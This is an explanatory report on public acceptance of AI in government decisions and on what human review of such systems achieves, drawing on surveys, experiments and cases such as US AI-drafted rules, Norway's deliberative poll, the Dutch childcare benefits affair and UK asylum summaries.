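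In a study of 62 judges, a minority made better decisions than the algorithm when they overruled it, apparently because they used relevant details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which do little to predict misconduct.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when other evidence shows it is wrong. On this evidence, judges in US courts mostly use their own judgment when they review risk scores, but their review doesn't reliably improve decisions. The high-quality studies cover only a few tools, almost all in the US. They examine scores that a judge can follow or ignore, not draft rulings written by a language model, which a busy judge could sign with much less effort than writing a different one.

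## Rule-making: surveys and experiments on AI that drafts or decides policy

Some governments now draft rules with language models. In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its staff how Google's Gemini could write regulations. A month later ProPublica reported a staff member's account that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule. Surveys suggest that people object less when AI helps a human choose a policy than when AI makes the choice itself.

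### The steps of making a rule

Suppose a transport ministry wants to limit how long lorry drivers can work. Its staff summarise crash studies and letters from drivers, someone drafts the text, someone chooses between a nine-hour and an eleven-hour limit, and a minister or parliament enacts the rule. AI could do the first three steps, leaving humans only to enact the rule. US agencies have used AI for all three.

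Summarising is the most established use of AI in rule-making. US agencies usually have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before issuing the final version. Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation, told a panel that agencies had been using AI to analyse these comments for years (Government Executive, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, 2026). *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a rule.

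The Department of Transportation wants AI to do much of the drafting too. According to ProPublica, the presenter at the December demonstration said Gemini could handle 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The department's general counsel later said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that rules needed only to be "good enough". *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that congressional staff and outside groups draft bills with Claude and ChatGPT.

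AI has also helped to choose policy. The Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, used an AI tool called SweetREX to look for rules to cut in more than a thousand sections of federal housing regulations. Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* describes the tool's recommendations as presumptively correct, because staff had to justify any disagreement in writing.

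In practice, drafting a rule is hard to separate from choosing the policy. *AI-Generated Regulation* (Raso 2025) compared a final rule drafted by a generative model with the one the Department of Transportation issued. The model summarised comments fairly well, but its policy recommendations depended too much on how many people held a view and too little on the strength of their evidence. Someone who checked only the draft's wording would have missed this. Newer models would probably do better, but a model asked for a complete draft must still make any policy choices its instructions leave open.

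### Where acceptance falls

No survey appears to cover all four steps with the same wording. The closest is Global Dialogues Round 9, in which the Collective Intelligence Project asked about several roles for AI in community decisions. Of the respondents, 77.2% said they would be more likely to take part in a decision if an AI sent them a personalised report on how it would affect their household. A third would rather get a quick answer from an AI applying existing rules than attend a longer meeting in person. As noted earlier, far fewer would base new rules on common ground that AI had found.

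These questions differ in more than the AI's role. The first measures interest in a service rather than whether people think it is permissible, and the second offers a way to avoid a long meeting. But the gap between applying rules and shaping them is wide, and it doesn't seem to come from a general dislike of AI in politics. Asked what kind of help they wanted with decisions about online content rules, 40.9% of respondents chose AI and 22.2% chose humans.

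Surveys about parliaments give a clearer comparison between AI that helps make decisions and AI that makes them. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) asked people in the UK and Japan in November 2024 how far they would support two uses of AI in politics over the next few years. The analysis covered 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan, and answers ran from 1 (do not support at all) to 5 (support completely).

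| Use of AI | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" | 1.40 | 2.21 |

The gap was about 0.7 standard deviations in the UK and 0.25 in Japan. In the UK, nearly four in five respondents completely rejected AI that takes decisions, and almost half completely rejected AI that only helps, close to the 45–54% of Americans who wanted no role for AI in parole. Leaving the decision to members of parliament therefore makes many people less opposed, but average support stays below the midpoint in both countries.

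The wording probably widened the gap. "Better decisions" implies a benefit that the other item doesn't mention, and "robots" may make people picture machines sitting in parliament. Pickering and colleagues also excluded people who answered "don't know" or skipped a question, a quarter of the UK sample, so the averages describe people with firmer opinions.

In the UK, people who trusted the government were somewhat more supportive of AI that helps politicians, but not more supportive of AI that replaces them, perhaps because people judge an AI adviser partly by whom it advises. In Japan, trust in government predicted support for both uses. British graduates were more supportive than other people of AI that helps politicians. They were less supportive of AI that replaces politicians once the researchers accounted for general attitudes to AI. Education seems to make people distinguish more between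 the two uses rather than make them more or less favourable to AI as a whole.

### A budget and a wind farm

The EU budget experiment is the best evidence on what approval by politicians adds. The researchers measured three kinds of legitimacy: input (citizens' chance to influence a decision), throughput (the quality of the process), and output (the quality of the result). They divided output legitimacy into whether the budget would achieve its goals and whether respondents accepted it.

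The table shows how far ratings on a five-point scale differed from those for politicians deciding alone.

| Type of legitimacy | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians pass |
|---|---|---|
| Input: citizens have a say | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Throughput: the process is fair, satisfactory and appropriate | −0.35 | −0.07 |
| Output: the budget will achieve its goals | −0.22 | −0.08 |
| Output: respondents accept the budget | −0.35 | +0.03 |

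AI alone was rated significantly worse than politicians on all four measures. When AI had politicians' approval, only its lower rating for citizens' say remained statistically significant. The other ratings were not necessarily equal, since the true difference in acceptance could be about 0.2 points in either direction.

Even without AI, politicians averaged only 1.90 out of 5 for giving citizens a say. Participants evidently felt they had little influence over the EU, but they thought an AI would give them even less. The researchers had also expected people to rate AI above politicians at achieving the budget's goals, since many people regard computers as objective. Politicians alone still scored highest, at 3.37 against 3.15 for AI alone, even though participants were told that the AI would use all available data to deliver optimal results.

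In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) report a later experiment with a better sample and a more concrete decision. In the summer of 2022, they asked 1,205 Germans, recruited to match the population in age, gender and education, about choosing land for wind turbines. One group read that an AI would propose sites using technical data and information on local acceptance. The other read that a citizens' council would propose them. In both cases, the sites would need the regional authority's approval.

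The AI version scored 0.23 points lower than the citizens' council version on how much say citizens have. It did about as well on fairness, on achieving the policy's goals and on acceptance, where the true gap is unlikely to exceed 0.2 points. This is a favourable result for AI, because a citizens' council gives residents more say than ordinary planning does. But the experiment had no group in which AI decided alone, so it can't show how much the authority's approval helped. Choosing sites is also less coercive than making a law that limits what everyone may do.

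Some participants also read a quotation from the economics minister that described energy as a weapon, but it made no significant difference to their acceptance of AI. This was a weak test of whether an emergency makes people readier to accept AI, since Germany was already in an energy crisis and participants who didn't read the quotation also saw some connection with national security.

Lünich and colleagues contrast their results with a German survey in which only about 15% favoured using AI in political decisions. They suggest that people judge a concrete proposal more pragmatically than the general idea. People who hear about "AI in political decisions" may also imagine that no official is involved.

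In both experiments, the clearest harm from using AI with official approval was that people felt they had less say. AI summaries of public comments could have the same effect, because reading comments is one of the few points at which an agency has to listen to citizens. Neither experiment tested this, but a summary could save staff weeks of work and still leave commenters feeling that nobody had heard them.

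### Polls in favour of AI government

A US poll published in December 2025 seems to contradict much of this evidence. In it, 41% of likely voters aged 18 to 39 supported giving an advanced AI system authority over most public policy, according to Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the survey of 1,496 people.

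Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives the full wording. The interviewers first told respondents that many Americans were unhappy with the effectiveness of government officials, agencies and politicians. They then asked whether, "if AI continues to improve", respondents would support taking power from "most human lawmakers" and giving it to AI. Of the respondents, 20% supported this strongly, 21% supported it somewhat, 49% opposed it and 10% weren't sure.

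That introduction reminds people of a reason to say yes but gives them none to say no. The question also offered no middle option, such as AI that proposes policies for lawmakers to approve. No comparison group saw a neutral question, so nobody can tell how much of the 41% came from the wording.

The other answers suggest that many respondents weren't weighing each proposal closely. Thirty-six percent would let AI determine individual rights, including free speech and property, and 35% would give it control of all the world's largest militaries, only 6 points fewer than would let it run domestic policy. Some people may have been agreeing with whatever was proposed, or protesting against the people now in charge.

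Several commentators prefer the second explanation. Robert Wyllie, a political scientist quoted by The Washington Times (2025), said the poll shows dissatisfaction with human government rather than optimism about technology. But 55% of conservatives supported AI control of policy, compared with 28% of liberals, while a Republican was president. A simple protest against the current government should have drawn more support from liberals. Heartland's Donald Kendal argues that conservatives are more cynical about institutions in general. They may also trust AI more, since Republicans have recently become more confident than Democrats that AI will act in the public interest.

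Surveys have found some support for AI government since at least 2019. In January of that year, IE University in Spain surveyed 2,500 adults in seven European countries, and a quarter preferred AI to politicians for policy decisions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?*. The 36.6% in Global Dialogues Round 9 who agreed that AI could make better decisions than elected representatives is close to the 37% that Zarinah Agnew, the Collective Intelligence Project's research director, gives for an earlier round. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes slight rises over three rounds in 2025.

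Only 3.7% of people wanted an AI to decide for their community. Even if all of them were among the 36.6% who thought AI could decide better than representatives, about nine in ten of that larger group preferred some other arrangement. Comparing the 36.6% with the 65.8% who said AI should never decide the rules is less revealing, because those shares add up to only 102.4% and could come from almost entirely different people.

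People can consistently think that AI would make better decisions than their representatives and still not want to give it the power to decide. The comparison with representatives also sets a low bar for people who feel ignored. In the same survey, 48.7% said that one of the main things keeping them from having a say was that their view would change nothing. About half of the respondents preferred to decide for themselves, and people who feel ignored might prefer this even if they rate AI above politicians.

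The age of the American sample and the introduction about unhappy Americans probably explain some of the difference between the polls. The prospect of better AI doesn't explain it, because the Heartland question assumed only that AI would keep improving, while the Global Dialogues question assumed that AI already decided more accurately than humans.

### Reactions to real uses

No published poll appears to have measured public reaction to a specific rule or law drafted by AI. Most recorded reactions come from people with a professional or political interest. Staff at the Department of Transportation told ProPublica that the plan to draft rules with AI seemed irresponsible, since mistakes in the department's rules can cause injuries and deaths. Student Defense (2025), a legal advocacy group, sued the US Education Department to find out whether it had used AI to review and answer public comments.

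South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, faced a public backlash in October 2026 after he cited Gemini to support his position on who could attend cabinet meetings, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). Coglianese summed up the complaint as "We elected a president, not an algorithm." Lee had made the decision himself and cited the AI only to defend it, so the episode suggests that even AI advice can reduce a politician's support. It doesn't show how many people objected, and opposition politicians had their own reasons to criticise him.

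American legislators have used AI more extensively but attracted less attention. NPR lists three who disclosed in 2023 and 2024 that they had drafted all or part of a bill with AI, including an Arizona representative who used ChatGPT for a bill on political deepfakes.

### What approval means for a rule

An official who approves an AI's refusal of a benefit claim affects one person and can check the refusal against that person's file. A legislature approves a rule once, and the rule then governs every case until somebody changes it. If an AI drafted an eligibility rule that wrongly excluded 1% of a million claimants, one careless vote would shut out 10,000 people. Officials who later checked each refusal against the rule would miss the mistake, because it would be in the rule itself.

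On the other hand, carefully reviewing a rule takes little time for each person it affects. Spending five minutes on each of a million claims would take more than 83,000 hours, while a thousand-hour review of the rule would take less than four seconds per claimant. A government that can't afford a human reviewer for every decision could still afford a very thorough review of its rules.

That review has to cover the choice of policy as well as the text. An official who receives a draft limiting lorry drivers to nine hours can confirm that it is clear and lawful without asking why the limit isn't eleven. One employee at the Department of Transportation expected that the staff's job would be "to proofread this machine product", which would be only nominal review of the choice of policy.

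SweetREX's users had even less reason to question its choices, because they had to write a justification only when they disagreed. A sensible safeguard would reverse this and make officials explain why they accept a recommendation. US law offers some support for this, since it already requires agencies to give reasons for their rules. Notice & Comment argues that an agency can't fully meet this duty if it doesn't know what influenced the model. According to Public Citizen, an advocacy group, the planned version of SweetREX would let the agency decide whether to require human approval.

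Careful review can also take more time than AI saves. According to Stan, a person who has advised the Office of Legislative Counsel, which turns US House members' ideas into legal text, said its lawyers spend longer fixing AI-drafted bills than they would spend writing them from scratch. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests that an agency promising both a 20-minute draft and a proper review may have to give up much of the speed.

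Legislators often vote for text they didn't write. Staff draft many bills, and lobbyists write some that legislators adopt with few changes, as legal experts told NPR. If a law gets its legitimacy from the vote, a law drafted by AI needn't be less legitimate than one drafted by a lobbyist. The EU budget experiment gives this view some support, because acceptance recovered when participants read that politicians would pass the AI's proposal. But participants may have imagined a real debate. An experiment could test this by telling some people that parliament debated and amended an AI's proposal, and others that it passed the proposal unread.

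Maggy Krell, a member of the California State Assembly, plans to introduce a constitutional amendment that would write this distinction into law. It would invalidate any law in which AI had replaced human decision-making, but still allow legislators to use AI for research and analysis. She hasn't explained how anyone would establish that a replacement had happened. If two-thirds of each chamber approves the amendment, it will go to the state's voters.

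## Whether discussion or direct experience changes people's answers

Information about AI in courts and benefits offices changes people's answers, but it can lower support as well as raise it. Getting used to AI may have less effect. When researchers gave American workers an algorithm as a boss, the workers' views on government AI stayed the same. These findings are reasons to doubt the common argument that people resist AI in these settings because they know little about it, and will accept it as they learn more or get used to it.

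### Why AI users' opinions can't settle the question

*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier observational studies found more support for AI among people who knew more about it. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) predicts a similar link with personal experience. Such a link doesn't show that experience makes people more supportive, because people who like AI also use it more. Suppose 50 people out of 100 like AI, the other 50 dislike it, and using it changes nobody's mind. If 40 of those who like it use it, and only 10 of the others do, then 80% of users like AI, compared with 20% of non-users.

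Surveys in Norway raise a similar problem. *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* (2025), from the Norwegian research project fAIrgov, reports the views of 4,206 citizens, 1,898 elected representatives and 2,979 public administrators. The administrators rated their knowledge of AI highest and were the most supportive of using it to resettle refugees, while citizens rated theirs lowest and were the most sceptical. Knowledge may have made the administrators more supportive, but they may also have favoured AI because it could save them work and would not decide where they live.

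Trends over time are also hard to interpret. According to fAIrgov, Norwegians' knowledge of AI and their support for government AI have risen together, whereas Swiss acceptance fell between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT was making AI familiar. The technology and the news about it were changing too, so neither trend isolates the effect of familiarity.

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found in cross-country data and six further studies that people who understood AI less were typically more receptive to it, because they were more likely to see it as magical. This counts against the idea that resistance to AI is generally a sign of ignorance. But the participants were consumers, and someone impressed by a chatbot may still not want software to sentence people.

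### A day of discussion in Norway

Arnesen and colleagues more directly tested the effect of learning about AI, using a deliberative poll. They randomly selected 24,001 people from Norway's population and recruited 207 of them, less than 1%. In June and September 2022, 118 participants discussed AI in the public sector, while the other 89, the control group, discussed carbon capture and storage. Both groups answered questions about AI before and after the discussions.

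Arnesen reports in *Enhancing public sector AI* that participants received briefing material in advance and then spent five hours online. They discussed policy proposals in small groups with an automated moderator and asked experts questions.

The discussions covered three decisions, all of which Norwegian officials were still making without AI:

- which municipality a refugee should settle in after getting permission to stay
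- whom the welfare agency, NAV, should invite to a meeting about returning to work after sick leave
- which prisoners to release on parole

Only the parole decision is clearly coercive. The welfare decision is especially mild because it concerns an invitation to a meeting, not a refusal of benefits.

The poll's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives average support on a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), where 4 is neutral.

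| Use of AI | Discussed AI: before | Discussed AI: after | Control group: before | Control group: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 |
| Inviting people on sick leave to a meeting | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 |
| Granting parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

For each decision, support rose by 0.8 to 1.0 points more among people who discussed AI than in the control group. These are large effects, more than half a standard deviation each. On average, participants went from mild opposition to AI in parole decisions to mild support. (The supplement's regression tables show effects of a similar size, but they appear to swap the labels for refugees and parole.)

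Parole still had the lowest support because it started lowest and discussion raised support for all three uses by about the same amount. After a day of discussion, participants were only slightly more favourable to AI in parole than they had been to the other two uses at the start. Parole trailed refugee settlement by 0.70 points before the event and 0.74 points afterwards. If people were warier about parole mainly because they knew less about it, learning more should have narrowed that gap.

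The low support for AI in parole decisions probably has more to do with punishment, or with the harm a mistake could do, than with predictions about individuals. Americans strongly oppose AI in decisions about punishment, and also algorithms that make inferences about individuals instead of groups, according to Columbia University's profile of the political scientist Shir Raviv. Parole involves both. But choosing whom to invite to a sick-leave meeting also depends on predicting how long one person will be off work, and participants supported using AI for that almost as much as for refugee settlement.

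The survey question was about using AI "when deciding" who should get parole and did not specify who would have the final say. Some participants may have imagined a case manager consulting a prediction, and the discussion may have led more of them to imagine this. People in the poll became more willing to see AI used in some way, but the poll did not measure how much of their support depended on a human making the decision.

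It is also unclear what changed their minds. Learning about AI may have played a part, since participants' ratings of their own knowledge rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but the discussion itself, the choice of experts or a wish to please the organisers could have too. They answered the final survey at the end of the event, so the change may not have lasted.

People who agree to spend five hours discussing policy are unusual. Of the participants, 61% had higher education, compared with 36% of those who didn't take part. Weighting by age, gender and county barely changed the results, but it couldn't correct for interest in the subject. Norwegians may also be unusually easy to reassure. *Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services* found that 20 people interviewed in Norway about a prototype AI welfare service were generally positive, partly because they had high trust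 in government.

A larger deliberative poll suggests that the shift isn't limited to Norway. Stanford researchers and Meta brought together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots. According to CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the researchers' lab, participants saw AI's impact more positively afterwards, especially those who had been unfamiliar with AI. This finding may not extend to parole decisions, because prisoners can't choose who makes them the way most people can choose whether to use a chatbot.

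*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* acknowledges that people who didn't take part in a deliberative poll may disagree with its results. A government could use the Norwegian results as a reason to explain its plans carefully, but not as evidence that the public already accepts AI in parole decisions.

### An algorithm as the boss

King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) summarises a field experiment in which Raviv and Yotam Margalit tested direct experience with American online workers. They asked whether workers would support an algorithm instead of a human making each of eight government decisions, which they had listed in their preregistration, *The Evolving Politics of using AI-based Algorithms in Public Policy* (2023). Four were granting parole, issuing restraining orders, approving visas and distributing food stamps. The other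 four were where to put police patrols, street lights and homeless shelters, and where to step up enforcement against illegal construction.

The workers first answered these questions in February 2023. Three days later they were invited to do a paid task, and those who accepted were told that either an algorithm or a named member of staff had judged how well the task suited them. Some got the task they wanted, for $3, while others were told they were less suitable and would earn only $1. The researchers had in fact assigned them at random, and everyone did the same work.

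For that job, workers read eight expert comments and rated how positive each one was. Some read comments mostly about AI's benefits, others read comments mostly about its dangers, and a comparison group read predictions about fashion. Four to seven days later, 1,502 workers completed the last of the three surveys, which appeared to come from a different employer so that they wouldn't connect it with the job.

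Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to workers' support for AI in public policy. The estimated effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.010 on a standardised scale, while reading about AI's benefits raised support by about 0.044. It didn't matter whether the algorithm had given the worker the better-paid task or the worse one. Margalit and Raviv had listed two hypotheses, that any exposure would raise support and that the effect would depend on how the encounter went.

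Workers whose boss was an algorithm were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the task. Some complained that an algorithm couldn't know how well they would perform, but they didn't apply that complaint to the government. Perhaps they saw no connection between a small online job and a visa office, or perhaps they were thinking about what would be good for society and gave their own experience little weight.

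Reading about AI, on the other hand, moved opinion in both directions. Workers who read about its benefits were 12 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to support using it to decide where to step up building enforcement, while those who read about its risks were 8 points less likely. Even workers who began as sceptics became more favourable after reading about the benefits, so they weren't simply dismissing evidence they disliked.

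This partly supports the claim that resistance comes from ignorance, since some sceptics evidently hadn't heard or thought about the case for AI. But some supporters hadn't considered the case against it. A public that knew more about AI could become more or less accepting, depending on what it learned.

Neither kind of information had much effect on views about parole or restraining orders, which were already among the least popular uses. This seems to conflict with the Norwegian poll, where support for AI in parole rose as much as support for the other uses. One possible reason is that the Norwegians spent hours on the subject and considered parole specifically, while the Americans read a few general comments during a short task. Another is that the American question described an algorithm replacing the human, while the Norwegian one left room for an official. In both countries, support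 for AI in parole remained lower than for milder decisions even after people learned about AI.

The workers' reasons may help explain this. Among those who read about benefits, 26% found a comment about AI's accuracy most persuasive, while only 7% chose one about AI being more consistent than emotional or tired humans. Among those who read about risks, the most common choices concerned racial discrimination (25.5%) and the use of data about groups to judge individuals (23%). Both worries apply to parole, because a risk score predicts what one prisoner will do from how similar people behaved.

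The workers dealt with their algorithmic boss only once, and the disappointed ones lost $2. The experiment is good evidence that a brief experience of this kind doesn't change people's views on government, but much weaker evidence about the effect of living with AI for years.

Using AI as a tool may also affect people differently from being judged by it. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave three office-style tasks to 1,041 working-age UK adults with ChatGPT accounts (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024). They encouraged about half, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Those encouraged to use it were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial to themselves or in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to consider it a serious threat or to want the government to limit it.

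Familiarity can therefore make people like AI more. But Haslberger and colleagues asked about AI in general, right after the tasks, not whether it should make official decisions. Someone who finds ChatGPT useful for writing emails learns little from that about whether it should decide parole cases. That would fit the US surveys, in which far more people use AI than before but few would let it make a parole or hiring decision unsupervised.

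### People who have faced such a decision

Neither the Norwegian poll nor the experiment with algorithmic bosses was designed to study people whom the state had sentenced, refused or sanctioned with the help of AI. Arnesen reports that Norway did not yet use AI in decisions that directly affected individuals, so there were hardly any such people to study there. Neither study included questions about rule-making, so they can't show whether people would get used to laws drafted by AI.

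People with first-hand experience could be more or less opposed to AI than everyone else. A claimant whose benefits stopped because of a software error might want an official to check every case, while a prisoner whose low risk score helped them get parole might trust the software more than the parole board. Benefit claimants in the US and UK were somewhat less willing than other people to let AI decide claims, which suggests that having more at stake makes people warier. But those claimants had dealt with welfare offices and may not have dealt with AI.

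To find out whether direct experience changes people's views on AI in government decisions, researchers would need to compare people who received similar decisions with and without AI. Interviewing people after an AI-assisted refusal wouldn't be enough, because people tend to resent a refusal whoever makes it. The randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment created suitable groups. If the defendants knew whether the judge had seen a risk score, a survey could have tested whether the use of AI in their own case changed what they thought courts should be allowed to do with it.

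## What human review amounts to in deployed systems

Most participants in the experiments on human review only read that a judge, a manager or a group of politicians would make the final decision, and had to imagine how careful the review would be. In a working agency, a reviewer may have two minutes or an hour for each case, and may see the evidence itself or only the software's description of it. In both the Dutch childcare benefits affair and the UK's use of AI in asylum cases, officials were formally in charge but lacked some of what they needed to catch mistakes.

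### What a reviewer needs

In the earlier example, a woman's claim for housing support looks suspicious because her last employer paid her late. The system proposes a refusal, and an official has to approve it. The official first needs time to check the claim. An official who reviews files for seven hours a day can spend 20 minutes on each of 21 files. If the agency expects 100 files a day, each gets about four minutes, which is enough to confirm that two income figures differ but probably not to call the employer.

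The official also needs information that doesn't come from the system. If the screen shows only the mismatch and the proposed refusal, the official can check the subtraction but can't find the reason for the mismatch, which is in the woman's payslips.

Finally, the official needs the authority to reject the proposal without being worse off for doing so. An agency can weaken that authority without formally removing it, either by demanding a written justification only from officials who disagree with the software, as the US housing department did with SweetREX, or by blaming officials for mistaken overrides but never for mistaken approvals.

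Even a reviewer who has all of this can increase the number of mistakes. Suppose the system proposes 1,000 refusals and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer who overturns 60% of the wrong refusals corrects 30 mistakes. If the same reviewer also overturns 4% of the 950 correct refusals, that adds 38 new mistakes, and the total rises from 50 to 58.

Let *e* be the share of the system's proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong proposals the reviewer overturns, and *f* the share of correct proposals the reviewer overturns. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. When 5% of proposals are wrong, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong proposal as a correct one.

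This test counts every mistake equally. A wrongful refusal often does more harm than a wrongful payment, which makes review worthwhile at a lower ratio. But the required ratio rises as the system improves, so a reviewer who was once useful may start to do harm.

### Officials who follow the machine

Automation bias can lead officials to follow wrong recommendations and to miss problems that the software didn't flag. The second error is harder to prevent, because nothing on the screen prompts the official to look further.

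In Polish job centres, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* (2019). AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, attributes this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and belief in the software's objectivity. The clerks might have agreed with nearly every profile, so the low override rate doesn't prove automation bias. But if they lacked the time to consider each case, their agreement is weak evidence that the profiles were right.

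Experimental results are less worrying. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, including one with 1,345 civil servants. They found that people followed a prediction from an algorithm no more closely than the same prediction from a human expert. But officials could treat software and experts alike and still follow too much bad advice from both.

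Research on US judges also found no sign of automation bias (see the section on sentencing). Judges hear about the case from lawyers and have little to fear from disagreeing with a risk score, while the Polish clerks had little time and worried about their supervisors. Working conditions may therefore matter more than a general tendency to trust computers, though no study has compared the two groups directly.

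### Whether oversight rules can work

The legal scholar Ben Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that governments rely on human oversight without evidence that it works. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty-three were proposed or enacted laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned two kinds of controversial US risk tools. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, while the strictest required meaningful human involvement.

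Green makes two objections. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the policies make flawed systems seem legitimate. An agency can adopt a poor algorithm because a human is supposedly checking it, then blame that person when the algorithm fails.

The court experiments support part of the second objection, because participants gave courts credit for even a brief review without any evidence that it would catch mistakes.

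The first objection is too sweeping if it means that review can't work at all. Some of the best evidence that it can comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose child-welfare tool is in Green's survey. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, the tool scores the risk to the child, and a call screener decides whether the county should investigate.

A technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The screeners couldn't see the correct score, but they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records.

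Screeners also reduced racial disparities. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, estimated that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in how often the county investigated, compared with 9% when screeners made the decisions. Both studies concern one county, and a smaller disparity doesn't by itself mean that more decisions were correct. But in both, officials used independent information to override flawed scores.

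The timing of the AI's advice may matter too. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants with the help of a supposed AI system. Wrong advice harmed their judgements more when they saw it before judging than when they saw it afterwards. An agency could therefore ask officials to record a provisional decision before showing them the AI's. That would protect their independence, but it would use up much of the time that AI was meant to save.

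Green would let government agencies keep using algorithms and human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. Allegheny's results are the kind of evidence an agency would need, but the county's researchers could collect them only because the tool was already in use. A trial on past cases, with known errors planted among them, would give an agency some evidence before anyone's benefits or liberty depended on the result.

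### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims an official should examine. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model gave each claim a score, and not having Dutch nationality raised it. An official examined the highest-scoring claims but got no explanation of why they had scored highly.

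Surveys would probably describe this kind of human review favourably, since the model only selected cases and a person handled each one. But the warnings were hard to dismiss because they came without reasons. If officials had known that a parent's nationality had raised the score, they could have discounted it. Instead, they could only look for something wrong with the claim, and it was often easy to find a missing document or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution.

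Small faults then led to large debts because the tax authority took an all-or-nothing approach. A parent who couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Appeals to human judges didn't solve the problem either, because the Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, upheld this approach until October 2019.

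In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned the following month, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party again won the most seats in the March 2021 election. The state began compensating tens of thousands of parents, and in 2021 the Dutch data-protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, including in the risk model.

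The affair is better evidence about human review than about AI. Officials chose some of the families through fraud investigations that didn't depend on the model, and the harsh repayment rule would have hurt families no matter how the authority selected them. Better software wouldn't have given reviewers a reason for each score or allowed them to demand a smaller repayment.

The scandal may also have changed how officials treat algorithms. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants, who took part shortly after the scandal, showed no such pattern. The researchers suspect the scandal made the civil servants more alert to discrimination, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

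### AI summaries of asylum interviews

In UK asylum cases, AI affects what caseworkers read before they decide. The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses an applicant's interview transcript, and its Asylum Policy Search tool answers questions about conditions in the applicant's country. Neither tool recommends an outcome. A Home Office spokesperson said that trained caseworkers make the decisions and use AI only to navigate interview records and policy information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

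Both tools write new text instead of pointing to passages in the original. If an applicant mentions on page 38 that the police came to her sister's house, and the summary omits this, the caseworker will learn of it only by reading the transcript. A human still makes the decision, but may not know an important fact.

In the summary tool's 2024 pilot, 60 caseworkers used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, with a comparison group of 15 others each time. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes per transcript instead of 72. Quality checks on a sample of decisions found similar results in both groups.

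Those quality checks are weak evidence of how well caseworkers catch bad summaries. In the pilot, technical specialists reviewed every summary before caseworkers used it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete.

Campaigners often cite the finding that 23% of users weren't fully confident in the summaries, but the survey had only 26 usable responses, so this was probably six people. None of the interviewees thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is also weak evidence that caseworkers weren't over-relying on the tool, because people affected by automation bias may not notice it.

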